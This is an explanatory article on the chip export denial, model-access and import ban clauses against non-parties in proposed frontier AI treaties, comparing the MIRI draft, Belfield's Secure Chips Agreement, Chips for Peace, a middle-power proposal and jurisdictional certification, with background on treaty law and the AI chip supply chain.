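# Chip export denial and import bans against non-parties in proposed frontier AI treaties

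## What a treaty can require of its members toward countries that stay out

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. Governments and researchers worry that such models could endanger public safety, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and several groups of researchers have drafted or outlined treaties that would set common rules for building them. Such a treaty binds only the countries that join it. A country that stays out (a non-party) could keep building the models without any rules, or take in firms that want to escape the treaty's rules. Many of the proposals therefore contain trade clauses, under which members would refuse to sell non-parties AI chips (the specialised processors used to train and run AI models), cut off their access to the models, or refuse to buy their AI products.

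No frontier AI treaty that requires members to deny chips to non-parties or ban imports from them is in force in late 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched one modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and thought such institutions might take years or decades to build. For now there are drafts, a long-established body of law on how treaties affect non-parties, and a chip industry with unusually few producers.

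### Treaties and states that have not consented

Under Article 34 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third State", meaning a state not party to it, without that state's consent. The rule comes from a maxim of Roman law and is much older than the Convention, so it also holds for countries that never ratified the Convention, including the United States.

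Articles 35 to 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how a treaty's terms can apply to a state that has not joined it. An obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the outside state expressly accepts it in writing. Once the state has accepted, the parties normally need its agreement to change or withdraw the obligation. A right does not need express acceptance, because the Convention presumes assent until the state indicates otherwise. Under Article 38, a treaty rule can also become customary international law, which binds states generally because they follow it as a matter of legal duty. That requires widespread practice, and there is none yet because no frontier AI treaty exists.

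A treaty among forty states can govern how those states behave toward a forty-first, but it could not forbid that state to train a large model or oblige it to admit inspectors. Environmental treaties have regulated members' conduct toward non-parties for decades, and *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) collects examples. Under Article 4 of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a party must not permit exports of the waste to a non-party or imports from one. This duty falls only on parties, so a non-party can't breach it, but it finds fewer countries willing to trade.

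Chip export denial and import bans may do a non-party considerable harm, but that harm alone gives it no legal complaint. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, separated a treaty's effect on an outsider's legal position from its effect on the outsider's interests. Military alliances worsen the security of the states they face, and customs agreements can reduce other countries' exports, yet states are free to conclude both so long as they respect the few peremptory norms that no treaty may override. An outsider whose interests alone are harmed can object politically, as the Soviet Union did in 1951 when it tried to talk Turkey out of joining the North Atlantic Treaty, but it has no legal means of objecting.

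Schweisfurth also rejected the view, held by some Soviet legal writers, that a state with a direct interest in a treaty has a right to take part in it. This is the harsher part of his argument for AI, because the members of a chip treaty could refuse to admit a country that wants to join. The trade clause would then apply to that country, which could not end the restriction by joining.

A country that signs because it needs chips has still given valid consent, at least on the wording of the Vienna Convention. Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was concluded through the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter, and refusing to sell chips is not force in that sense.

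The main legal constraint on members comes from promises they have already made in other treaties. Suppose two countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and only one of them then joins an AI treaty. Under Article 30 of the Convention, the treaty to which both belong governs their relations with each other, so the non-party keeps its WTO rights against the country that joined. Schweisfurth makes the same point about most-favoured-nation clauses, which promise a country treatment as good as any other country gets. A claim under such a clause rests on the earlier treaty that contains the promise, and the later treaty only triggers it. Trade law determines whether those rights would defeat a chip embargo.

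### Denying chips, denying models, refusing imports

A chip denial clause bars members from selling or transferring AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties. Chips need replacing after a few years, so denial starts to take effect as a country's existing stock ages. A chip factory produces processors for much longer, and a country that has acquired one depends far less on other countries' export policies. This is a reason to be stricter about equipment than about chips.

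Chip denial leaves a gap, because a country can use an AI model without owning the hardware that produced it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that using a system takes much less computing than building it, so many firms and states could use even the most advanced systems once they had the trained models. A clause on model access would address this by barring members' firms from serving users in non-parties over the internet or giving them a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can run. A firm can later cut off internet service, but it cannot take back weights that have been copied, and a developer that publishes weights openly makes them available to non-parties too.

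A company in a non-party can rent processors in a member's data centre without owning any chips or, necessarily, a model. A treaty has to state whether it forbids this or allows it on the grounds that the chips stay where members can watch them.

An import ban clause restricts what members buy from countries outside the treaty. In the version that Trager and colleagues propose, an international body would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard, and states would use their own domestic law to prohibit imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from countries without a certificate. That phrase could cover only AI services and software, or it could extend to a machine part that an engineer designed with the help of an uncertified model, which customs officers could not tell from any other part. AI chips are much easier to police at a border because they have recognisable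 physical features, such as an unusually large amount of fast memory.

### What the clauses are for

Advocates of these clauses give several reasons for them, and a clause that serves one purpose well may serve another badly.

One purpose of these measures is to keep dangerous capability out of the hands of countries that have accepted no rules for it. Belfield openly borrows this logic from nuclear export control, proposing that a state without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. Denying chips or model access serves this aim directly. An import ban serves it only indirectly, by making uncertified AI less profitable, and would do almost nothing to restrain a military programme that sells nothing abroad. Trager and colleagues confine their proposal to civilian AI.

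The clauses are also meant to stop firms and research from moving to non-parties. If members impose costly safety rules and non-parties do not, a company can relocate, train its model there and sell the result back to members. Trager and colleagues expect that regulation country by country would leave some jurisdictions with inadequate rules, and they worry that competition would push firms and states to take greater risks. De Anzizu describes a close parallel in environmental law. When a treaty lacks trade rules for non-parties, she argues, those countries have an economic incentive to raise production and sell to members and to one another, which hurts industries in member countries. Her note comes from the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy organisation that was pressing for strong clauses in a plastics treaty, but the mechanism she describes doesn't depend on her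 view of plastics. An import ban directly counters relocation by removing the market that the relocated firm hoped to serve. Chip denial also helps by denying the firm the hardware it would need.

Chip export denial and import bans can also give a country a reason to join regardless of its opinion of AI risk, since it would lose chips or customers by staying out and regain them by signing.

Drafters have to decide whether to exempt countries that follow the rules without joining. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, lets members export to a non-party that shows it is complying. The same exemption in an AI treaty would cost little in safety, because the exempt country would be following the rules and firms could not move there to escape them. It would remove much of the pressure to ratify, though, since the country could get chips without joining. Drafters also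 have to consider that a country might join, buy chips or build a factory, and then withdraw. A drafter who mainly wants to recruit members should end restrictions on the day a country joins, while one more worried about capability would hold the equipment back for longer.

### Why the clauses concentrate on chips

Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of simple calculations over a large body of data. Each arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Belfield puts GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. In 2024 he described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny.

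Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase in computing power possible by 2030, which would need tens of millions of processors equivalent to Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, and about 5 gigawatts of power. Work on that scale takes expensive hardware that is hard to hide and that a seller can withhold, whereas data and research ideas are much harder to stop at a border. He acknowledges that his case assumes progress will keep depending on more computing power. If that stopped being true, or if better algorithms or training spread over many small sites made large clusters unnecessary, he writes that his proposals would be "much less motivating".

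The other attraction is that few firms make the hardware. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that coordinate nuclear exports, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, by Belfield's count. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

The chain begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes.

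Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but hire a foundry, or contract manufacturer, to fabricate them. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC at 73% for the same quarter. Both figures cover contract chips of every kind, including cheap ones made on old equipment. IDC (2026), which also counts firms that manufacture their own designs, expected TSMC to reach 44% this year. AI chips depend on the newest production processes, where TSMC's share is higher than any of these figures and is commonly estimated at around nine-tenths. TrendForce found that demand for AI processors had kept TSMC's lines for two of those processes, 5/4-nanometre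 and 3-nanometre, fully booked.

Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they show that TSMC's rivals can make very advanced chips, but not that they can supply AI data centres in volume.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of this market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the figures are rounded). A year earlier, their shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. The ranking can change quickly even while the same three companies remain the only suppliers. If a fourth supplier emerges, it is most likely to be in China,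 where the memory maker CXMT's share of the broader market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, rose from 4% to 10% over the same year.

Packaging, the last main stage, joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC uses a method called CoWoS, and IDC reported in March 2026 that the company had raised its monthly capacity target to 125,000 wafers. Packaging is less concentrated than the earlier stages. SemiMedia reported that two other Taiwanese packaging firms, ASE and SPIL, have taken overflow orders from AI chip production, and Counterpoint expected the industry's advanced packaging capacity to double in 2026.

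A few governments could restrict most of the world's supply at these stages: the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for fabrication and packaging, South Korea and the United States for memory, and the United States again for chip design. A denial clause that all of them observed would leave a non-party few places to buy. If one of them stayed out, there would be heavy leakage at that stage, meaning that restricted goods would reach non-parties despite the clause. Most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not simply sign as one. (The WTO got around this by admitting it as a "separate customs territory".) A non-party with its own chip industry, as China would be if it stayed out, would depend less on these suppliers than one that imports everything.

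### The evidence available

No such treaty is in force, so the evidence on how these clauses would affect the countries they target is indirect. The draft texts show what members would have to do, but not whether governments would sign. Economic models of clubs and sanctions predict when a penalty for staying out would change a government's choice, but they rely on assumptions about costs that no one has measured for AI. Older treaties with trade clauses against non-parties have produced actual results, but for goods that differ from AI chips in price, substitutes and military value. WTO rulings are relevant to whether the clauses are lawful, but have little to do with whether they work. The chip controls that the United States and other governments already run are the closest existing test of denial. They provide evidence on smuggling and on substitution by domestic producers, but they include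 no standing offer to lift the restrictions for a country that joins a treaty. The only evidence on whether the clauses would harden rival blocs comes from the alignments that states are forming around AI, and it goes out of date fastest.

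## Draft treaties that deny chips to non-parties

The most detailed chip denial clause so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long argued that AI far more capable than people could wipe them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit to train, so new models would have to be trained with far less compute than GPT-4. Members could keep using the models they already have, but a non-party that kept training would soon have better ones, which explains why the draft treats non-parties so severely.

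An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The two versions share most of their wording on chips but differ considerably on who governs.

### Who may own AI chips

Article I of the MIRI agreement commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Only parties may carry out AI activities that are acceptable only under international supervision, or own or operate AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The article denies non-parties this access.

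This rule does not bind non-parties, because they have not consented to it. It is a promise among the members to "assist, or not impede" reasonable steps by other members to stop non-parties from building superintelligence. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is weaker, since the states with nuclear weapons promise only not to help others get them. Scher and colleagues want the stronger wording because they think a single failure anywhere could be fatal. They note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT.

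A definition in Article II adds to the burden on non-parties by having members assume that any AI development beyond the agreed limits aims at superintelligence, unless the treaty body has authorised it. Members would therefore assume that a non-party training a very large translation model was pursuing superintelligence, whatever it intended. A member in the same position could apply for an exemption, which the agreement allows for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

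### What members may sell, and to whom

Article VI turns the promise into export rules. An international staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would authorise and track every sale or transfer of AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but each equipment sale between members needs the consent of every state on the treaty's Executive Council, which weighs the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Sales of chips or equipment to buyers in non-parties face a presumption of denial, meaning the regulator refuses unless the applicant shows why it should agree.

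A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban, but the draft lists no grounds for overcoming it. The draft also lacks an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's for countries that comply without joining. A country that kept to every limit but did not sign would have to argue its case each time it wanted chips.

Article VI also sets no minimum quantity for exports. The agreement's definition of AI chips includes graphics processors and possibly other hardware that people could adapt for AI, so on a literal reading a shop could not post one gaming card to a customer in a non-party without special permission. Inside member countries, by contrast, inspectors would leave alone any cluster with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which would have to deal with small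 exports.

Taiwan is a harder problem because it could not simply sign as a state. Without a special arrangement it would count as a non-party, and ASML would face a presumption of denial on every machine it wanted to send to TSMC. The commentary suggests copying Taiwan's position under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but declares that it accepts the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The fifteen articles do not provide for such an arrangement, so negotiators would have to add one or settle it separately before the treaty took effect.

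Article XV of the draft is meant to stop countries from joining, stocking up on chips and then leaving. A departing member must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip floor, along with its advanced chip-making equipment. A government that is leaving in order to build superintelligence is the least likely to comply, a problem the commentary acknowledges by citing North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. The commentary offers stronger options, such as off-switches that let the United States and China each shut down the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence.

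Article XV could also discourage countries from joining, because a member that withdraws must surrender its chips, while a non-party keeps the chips it has. A government that owns a large stock and doubts whether the treaty will last has a reason not to join.

### Chips that are not AI chips

Paragraph 5 of Article VI bars members from selling "advanced computer chips" unrelated to AI, or the equipment for making them, to non-parties unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the sale. The agreement defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre or more advanced process.

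Foundries began producing 28-nanometre chips in volume around 2011 and still use the process for ordinary parts in cars, televisions and network equipment. Current phone and laptop processors, made on newer processes, also fall under the clause. The treaty is concerned with AI chips, which are a tiny part of this trade. Belfield cites an estimate he made with co-authors that state-of-the-art AI chips are less than 1% of chips made on processes finer than 7 nanometres and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The paragraph does not settle whether a finished phone or car counts as a transfer of the chips inside it.

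The commentary gives no reason for setting the threshold so far from the frontier. There is a fair argument for it in the case of equipment, because the lithography machines used at 28 nanometres can produce much finer patterns if a factory exposes each wafer several times. China's SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way. A non-party that could freely buy such machines for its car industry would have part of what it needs to make AI chips. The argument is much weaker for finished chips, because chips like the controllers in washing machines are not used to train frontier models.

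The harm from paragraph 5 would depend on how the Technical Body used it, because the paragraph has no presumption for or against a sale and no criteria for deciding. The staff could approve ordinary trade and only keep records. They could also hold up parts that a non-party's factories need, which would put much more pressure on its government than the loss of AI chips alone. Such delays would cost members' exporters a large market and give non-parties a strong reason to build their own 28-nanometre plants. A restriction on washing-machine parts would also be harder to defend as a safety measure if a non-party challenged it under WTO rules.

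### Renting chips and using models

Article VI applies to transfers of hardware, so it leaves cloud rental open to non-parties. Scher and colleagues accept this because inspectors would already be monitoring the rented processors. The host country would have to stop any customer from training above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty's limits would apply in practice to firms from non-party countries that rented there.

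The commentary adds that, if necessary, members could also bar non-parties from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet. The same option appears in the notes at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but neither version makes it part of the treaty.

If non-parties can rent chips and use models freely, they get many of the benefits of membership without signing, so the chip clause does less to recruit them. If members cut them off, non-parties have more reason to smuggle chips or build their own, and nobody could inspect how they used those chips. Leaving rental open seems safer, at least under a treaty that has frozen training. Members would then be serving models that already exist, so cutting off access would mostly be a way of applying pressure.

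### Who decides

The two MIRI texts have almost the same rules on sales to non-parties, but different bodies apply them. In the web draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, an International Superintelligence Agency runs the treaty. Each member has one vote in a conference of all members. A fifteen-member council, with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, makes most decisions by majority.

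Scher and colleagues replace this with an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. It acts only when both agree, and either can veto a decision of the Technical Body, such as approval of a car chip sale to a non-party. The council can amend the treaty without a vote of the other treaty members, who may only recommend changes. Under the web draft, an amendment fails if any member rejects it.

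The change affects what a country gets by joining. Under the later text, a member that wanted to carry out a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Under the web draft, the agency reviews such runs, and a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days, although it may extend the period. The later text also makes equipment sales between members harder, because both governments must agree to them, while the web draft requires only a risk assessment. Under the later text, a mid-sized country would be accepting a good deal of supervision by two powers in return for chips.

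Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council by arguing that most frontier AI development takes place in the two countries, that no agreement could work without them, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect other powerful states to join the council later, and they think a coalition with both countries in it would attract nearly everyone else. They may well be right that chips would draw states in, because a non-party would have no large supplier left. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

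Neither text has an article on how a country joins or whether members can reject an applicant, although the commentary expresses a wish for as many members as possible.

If export denial fails, Article XII of both drafts provides for trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it permits members to use force against both non-parties and other members when there is credible evidence of work towards superintelligence.

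### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal has a milder aim. He wants frontier training to continue under regulation and would use chip supply to bring countries into the system.

A state would first adopt its own rules for frontier AI, such as requiring risk assessments before large training runs, protection against model theft, and independent tests before release. An International AI Agency would then check the rules and their enforcement against a common set of safeguards. Once the agency had found the state compliant, members could sell it state-of-the-art AI chips in large quantities. If the state later dropped its rules, the sales would stop until it restored them. In their proposal to close markets to uncertified countries, Trager and colleagues use the same kind of certification to decide what members may buy.

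Belfield's proposal is modeled on Article III of the NPT, which lets members supply nuclear material and processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply. The importing state gets a useful technology and accepts inspection in return. Belfield's proposal is stricter in one way, because its agency would judge a country's whole system of AI regulation, whereas Article III applies safeguards to the material supplied. The NPT also commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, but the countries that supply chips would give up nothing comparable. In the same paper, Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together.

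Belfield expects the complaint that his scheme divides the world into those who may have a dangerous technology and those who may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that had no effective frontier regulation in 2024 and might resent having to regulate their own developers to get chips. Countries that meet this condition could train models as large as they can afford, whereas those that join the MIRI agreement have to give up large training runs altogether.

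The scheme is also much narrower than MIRI's. It covers only the most advanced AI chips, the most advanced equipment for making them, and exports in large quantities, so a university buying a handful of processors would be unaffected. As a middle course, Belfield mentions that members could sell limited chips to countries that did not qualify for the full version. Manufacturers could limit how fast these chips exchange data with other chips, which makes it hard to join thousands of them into a training cluster.

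In his timetable, supplier countries would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only as the last step. They would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would then add audits, so that a missing chip could be traced to its last recorded holder, and later build security features into the chips. Each of these earlier steps helps enforce existing export controls, so governments could take them before deciding on a treaty.

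Few governments would need to agree at the start. Belfield adds only Japan to the four main supplier countries. He argues that they would take part because a country with costly safety rules will not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", where developers go to avoid such rules, much as companies use tax havens to avoid taxes.

Belfield's argument is weakest on China. He presents the agreement as an improvement for China because it could earn access to chips by regulating, which the existing controls don't allow. But he also thinks it more likely that the agency would consist of American allies without China. An agency made up of China's rivals might find it hard to judge Chinese compliance fairly, or to convince Beijing that it had, and the offer of certification has no value to China if it cannot get certified. Unless the agency admitted China, or at least agreed to inspect it, the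 Secure Chips Agreement would leave China roughly where the present controls do.

The other objection he addresses is smuggling. He answers that the incentive to smuggle already exists under current controls, and that most assessments at the time found little smuggling. A year later Scher and colleagues wrote that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They do not explain how they reached this range, so it is a rough guess. Even 100,000 H100s, if assembled in one place, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two weeks.

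### Chips for Peace and the middle-power agreement

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published by Lawfare in 2024, takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. O'Keefe outlines a framework for the United States and its allies but does not draft treaty articles. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to keep non-members from undercutting these commitments, using tools such as export controls on AI chips.

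The chip controls therefore have a supporting role in O'Keefe's scheme, which offers countries that join a share of the benefits as well as access to hardware. The share of the benefits may appeal to countries that have no plans to train frontier models and little need for the chips.

The drafts so far depend on the United States, China or both. In a 2025 proposal, Alex Amadori and co-authors ask how middle powers could prevent superintelligence if neither superpower cooperated at first. Members of their proposed agreement would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them, aiming to bring the superpowers in eventually.

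Here the non-parties are the superpowers. The coalition would have some power over them if it included the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, and South Korea, which makes memory chips. But both countries depend on American customers and components, and South Korea relies on the United States for its defence. The superpowers could also retaliate against members much more forcefully than an ordinary non-party could. They already have large stocks of chips, so a cut in supply would take years to limit what they could train.

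### Drafts without a chip clause

The articles of Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* do not restrict the sale of chips or equipment to non-parties. The proposed treaty sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same threshold as MIRI's, and starts regulation at 10²¹ FLOP. Members must report where they have large concentrations of advanced hardware. The preamble, which imposes no duties, supports efforts to "safeguard" the production and trade of such hardware.

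The closest thing to a denial clause in Miotti's draft is a ban on transferring AI systems above the cap. The ban applies to every recipient, member or not, so it does not disadvantage countries that stay out. Article VII commits members to see that the benefits of safe AI are distributed globally, and it does not require a country to sign to receive them. A government that refused to join could keep buying chips, train as it liked and still expect a share of the benefits. The draft provides for negotiations on an agency to enforce the treaty, and those could produce a trade clause later.

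The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory has promoted since 2024, would have government AI safety institutes audit developers above a compute threshold. The institutes could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. These core commitments cover how members regulate developers and include no rule on selling chips to non-parties.

Leaving out a clause that denies chips to non-parties makes a treaty easier to sign, since no exporter loses a customer. But members then bear the whole burden of restraint, while firms in non-parties continue as before.

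### What a chip clause does not reach

An export ban restricts a non-party's supply of new chips but doesn't remove the ones it already has. How much this matters depends on the size of the training runs that members want to prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100s, which would have cost about $3 million in 2025, could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 117 days. Many countries already have that many. A 10²⁶ FLOP run in the same time would take 10,000 H100s, and far fewer countries could gather that many without help.

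Belfield argues that stockpiling does little good, because chips improve so quickly that a country cut off from new ones soon falls behind. This is true while the AI frontier keeps advancing. Members of the MIRI agreement would stop that advance, so an old chip in a non-party would remain as useful for overtaking them as it was on the day it was bought. Existing stocks are therefore a greater threat to a treaty that freezes AI than to one that only regulates it.

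Denying chips also does not stop non-parties from obtaining published models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of the developers have released the weights. The MIRI agreement forbids members to retrain these models with more than 10²³ FLOP, but a non-party could reach that limit in about twelve days on 100 H100s.

Researchers are the hardest resource to keep from non-parties. A treaty that halts research puts many people who know how to build frontier models out of work, which gives them a reason to move to a non-party. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group essential to building frontier models is probably in the hundreds. A non-party could hire a useful team without attracting much notice.

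Their draft comes closer to the problem than the others. Article VIII forbids members to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or to supply tools for it, so a university in a member country could not work on it with a laboratory in a non-party. Article IX has inspectors interview former workers in restricted fields and monitor their employment. The earlier web draft at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has inspectors monitor their "whereabouts", a word the later version omits. Neither draft forbids emigration. A ban on leaving would be ugly to enforce and would conflict with the freedom to leave one's country, which human rights law protects with some exceptions for national security.

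The commentary suggests paying researchers to stay in permitted work. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which the United States and other countries set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs. Because the program would support a few thousand people, it would be cheap compared with most of the treaty's other costs. Members would also grant asylum to people who report dangerous AI work, which might draw some researchers out of non-parties.

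The chip clause helps limit what researchers could achieve after leaving, though it does not stop them from leaving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in four years, which is within reach of the 100 H100s. But the estimate describes a period when thousands of people were publishing and competing. A few dozen emigrants, cut off from colleagues in member countries and short of processors for their experiments, would probably improve algorithms much more slowly.

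Belfield's agreement does not restrict research, so a scientist who moves to a compute haven takes no knowledge that was forbidden at home. The only obstacle there is the lack of chips. Losing engineers who know how to manufacture chips is therefore more serious than losing model builders, because the engineers could help a non-party make its own. Scher and colleagues think this risk is limited because a small group would struggle to build a chip factory without the industry's specialised suppliers. They suggest monitoring the companies but not most of their employees.

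### The drafts compared

The table compares how the drafts treat trade with non-parties. The MIRI texts restrict trade with countries that have not signed, whereas Belfield's draft restricts trade with countries whose rules no agency has found adequate.

| Draft | What members withhold | From whom | Exceptions | What joining brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues | AI chips and chip-making equipment; other chips at 28 nanometres or finer need authorisation | Non-parties and firms based in them | Case by case; cloud rental and model access stay open unless members close them | Chips, under inspection; equipment if the United States and China both agree |
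| MIRI web draft, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The same | The same | The same | Chips, under inspection; equipment after a risk assessment; a vote in the conference |
| Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield | Large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, and the equipment for making them | States that the agency has not found compliant | Small quantities, ordinary chips, possibly chips with limited networking | Chip imports for as long as the state complies |
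| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | AI chips, among other possible controls | Non-members | Left open | Chips and a share in the benefits of frontier AI |
| Middle-power agreement, Amadori and co-authors | AI hardware and software; members also restrict imports of AI services | Non-members, including superpowers | Left open here | Normal AI trade with the coalition |
| Compute-cap treaty, Miotti | No chips; only AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Everyone, members included | None | No trade advantage |
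| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | No chips under its core commitments | – | – | No trade advantage |

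## The proposal to certify countries and close markets to the rest

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed that an International AI Organization (IAIO), which no government has set up, certify countries. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them chips and models. A country that makes its own AI chips can largely ignore a chip embargo, but its AI companies may still want foreign customers. The import ban would keep those companies out of certified countries' markets unless their own country was certified.

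### What a country would have to do

The IAIO would certify a country's regulatory system as a whole and leave individual firms and models to national regulators. To pass, a country would have to write the agreed standards into its law and be able to enforce them. Because enforcement is harder to judge from outside than the law itself, Trager and colleagues suggest assessing results, as the Financial Action Task Force does for national measures against money laundering.

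They sketch one possible set of standards, built on licences. A developer would need a licence for any model above a certain training size, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. It would tell the regulator beforehand about the training method, data and hardware, and either the developer or an outside tester would assess the model's dangers. Companies that train large models would also need a separate company licence, based on their security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need a licence too, and would have to account for all the chips they bought, report customers who were training frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

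Licensing under this proposal would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's draft uses as a ceiling. A certified country could let its companies train models of any size that its regulator approved, so a country with large AI companies would give up far less than under the MIRI agreement.

Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators deal with the companies, mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector studying a frontier developer closely could pick up its methods and take them home, and the countries with the most advanced companies would probably not allow that. But the IAIO would then learn about those companies mostly from governments that want them to succeed. If a regulator was lenient with a national champion, the IAIO might not find out. Belfield's agency would look more directly at firms and data centres, although he regards the two approaches as points on a spectrum.

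A country without expert regulators could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, while its own authorities imposed any penalties. That would cost less than building a regulator, might get a small country certified sooner, and could make the country's claims easier to believe. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to those of an elevator company and said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator would be less credible.

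Setting the standards raises the secrecy problem again. Because algorithms keep improving, the IAIO could not keep a FLOP threshold up to date without knowing how efficient the newest methods were. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, but concede that this would persuade fewer people. Unexplained standards would be a particular problem in a scheme that closes markets to countries that fall short, because a standard recommended by a rival could easily look like protectionism.

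The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO would be a United Nations agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private bodies. Its board might reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. In his slides on the proposal, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, co-author Harack (2024) counts it as an advantage that the scheme needs no treaty. Countries could act through their own trade laws. That would make the scheme quicker to start but also easier to leave, because a government could repeal its import law without the year's notice that MIRI's draft requires. A treaty could still take over the certification system and add a notice period.

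### The two trade rules

Under the import rule, a certified country would allow the import or sale of AI products only if their supply chains involved no uncertified country. Because the rule covers sale as well as import, a domestic firm could not build a product around a model from an uncertified country and sell it locally. Trager and colleagues expect that, if most large markets adopted the rule, any country with a commercial AI industry would have a strong incentive to get certified.

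The export rule would cover chips and other inputs, AI models, and finished AI products. Certified countries would tell one another about sensitive sales and agree not to undercut each other, so that a buyer refused by one country could not go to another. Groups of exporting states already work this way for missile technology and for chemicals and equipment that could go into weapons.

The import rule would put the most pressure on a country that sells AI abroad, while a country that buys all its chips and exports no AI would care mainly about the export rule.

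Trager and colleagues describe certification as probably necessary but not sufficient for obtaining chips, because governments already restrict AI technology for other reasons. The United States could keep refusing chips to China even if China were certified, which makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept but much less attractive to Beijing. Under Belfield's scheme, by contrast, a country that qualifies can buy chips for as long as it keeps the scheme's rules.

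Some members might also refuse to buy from a country's firms unless the IAIO inspected those firms directly. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and could undermine the whole system, since a country would gain less from a certificate that left some markets closed.

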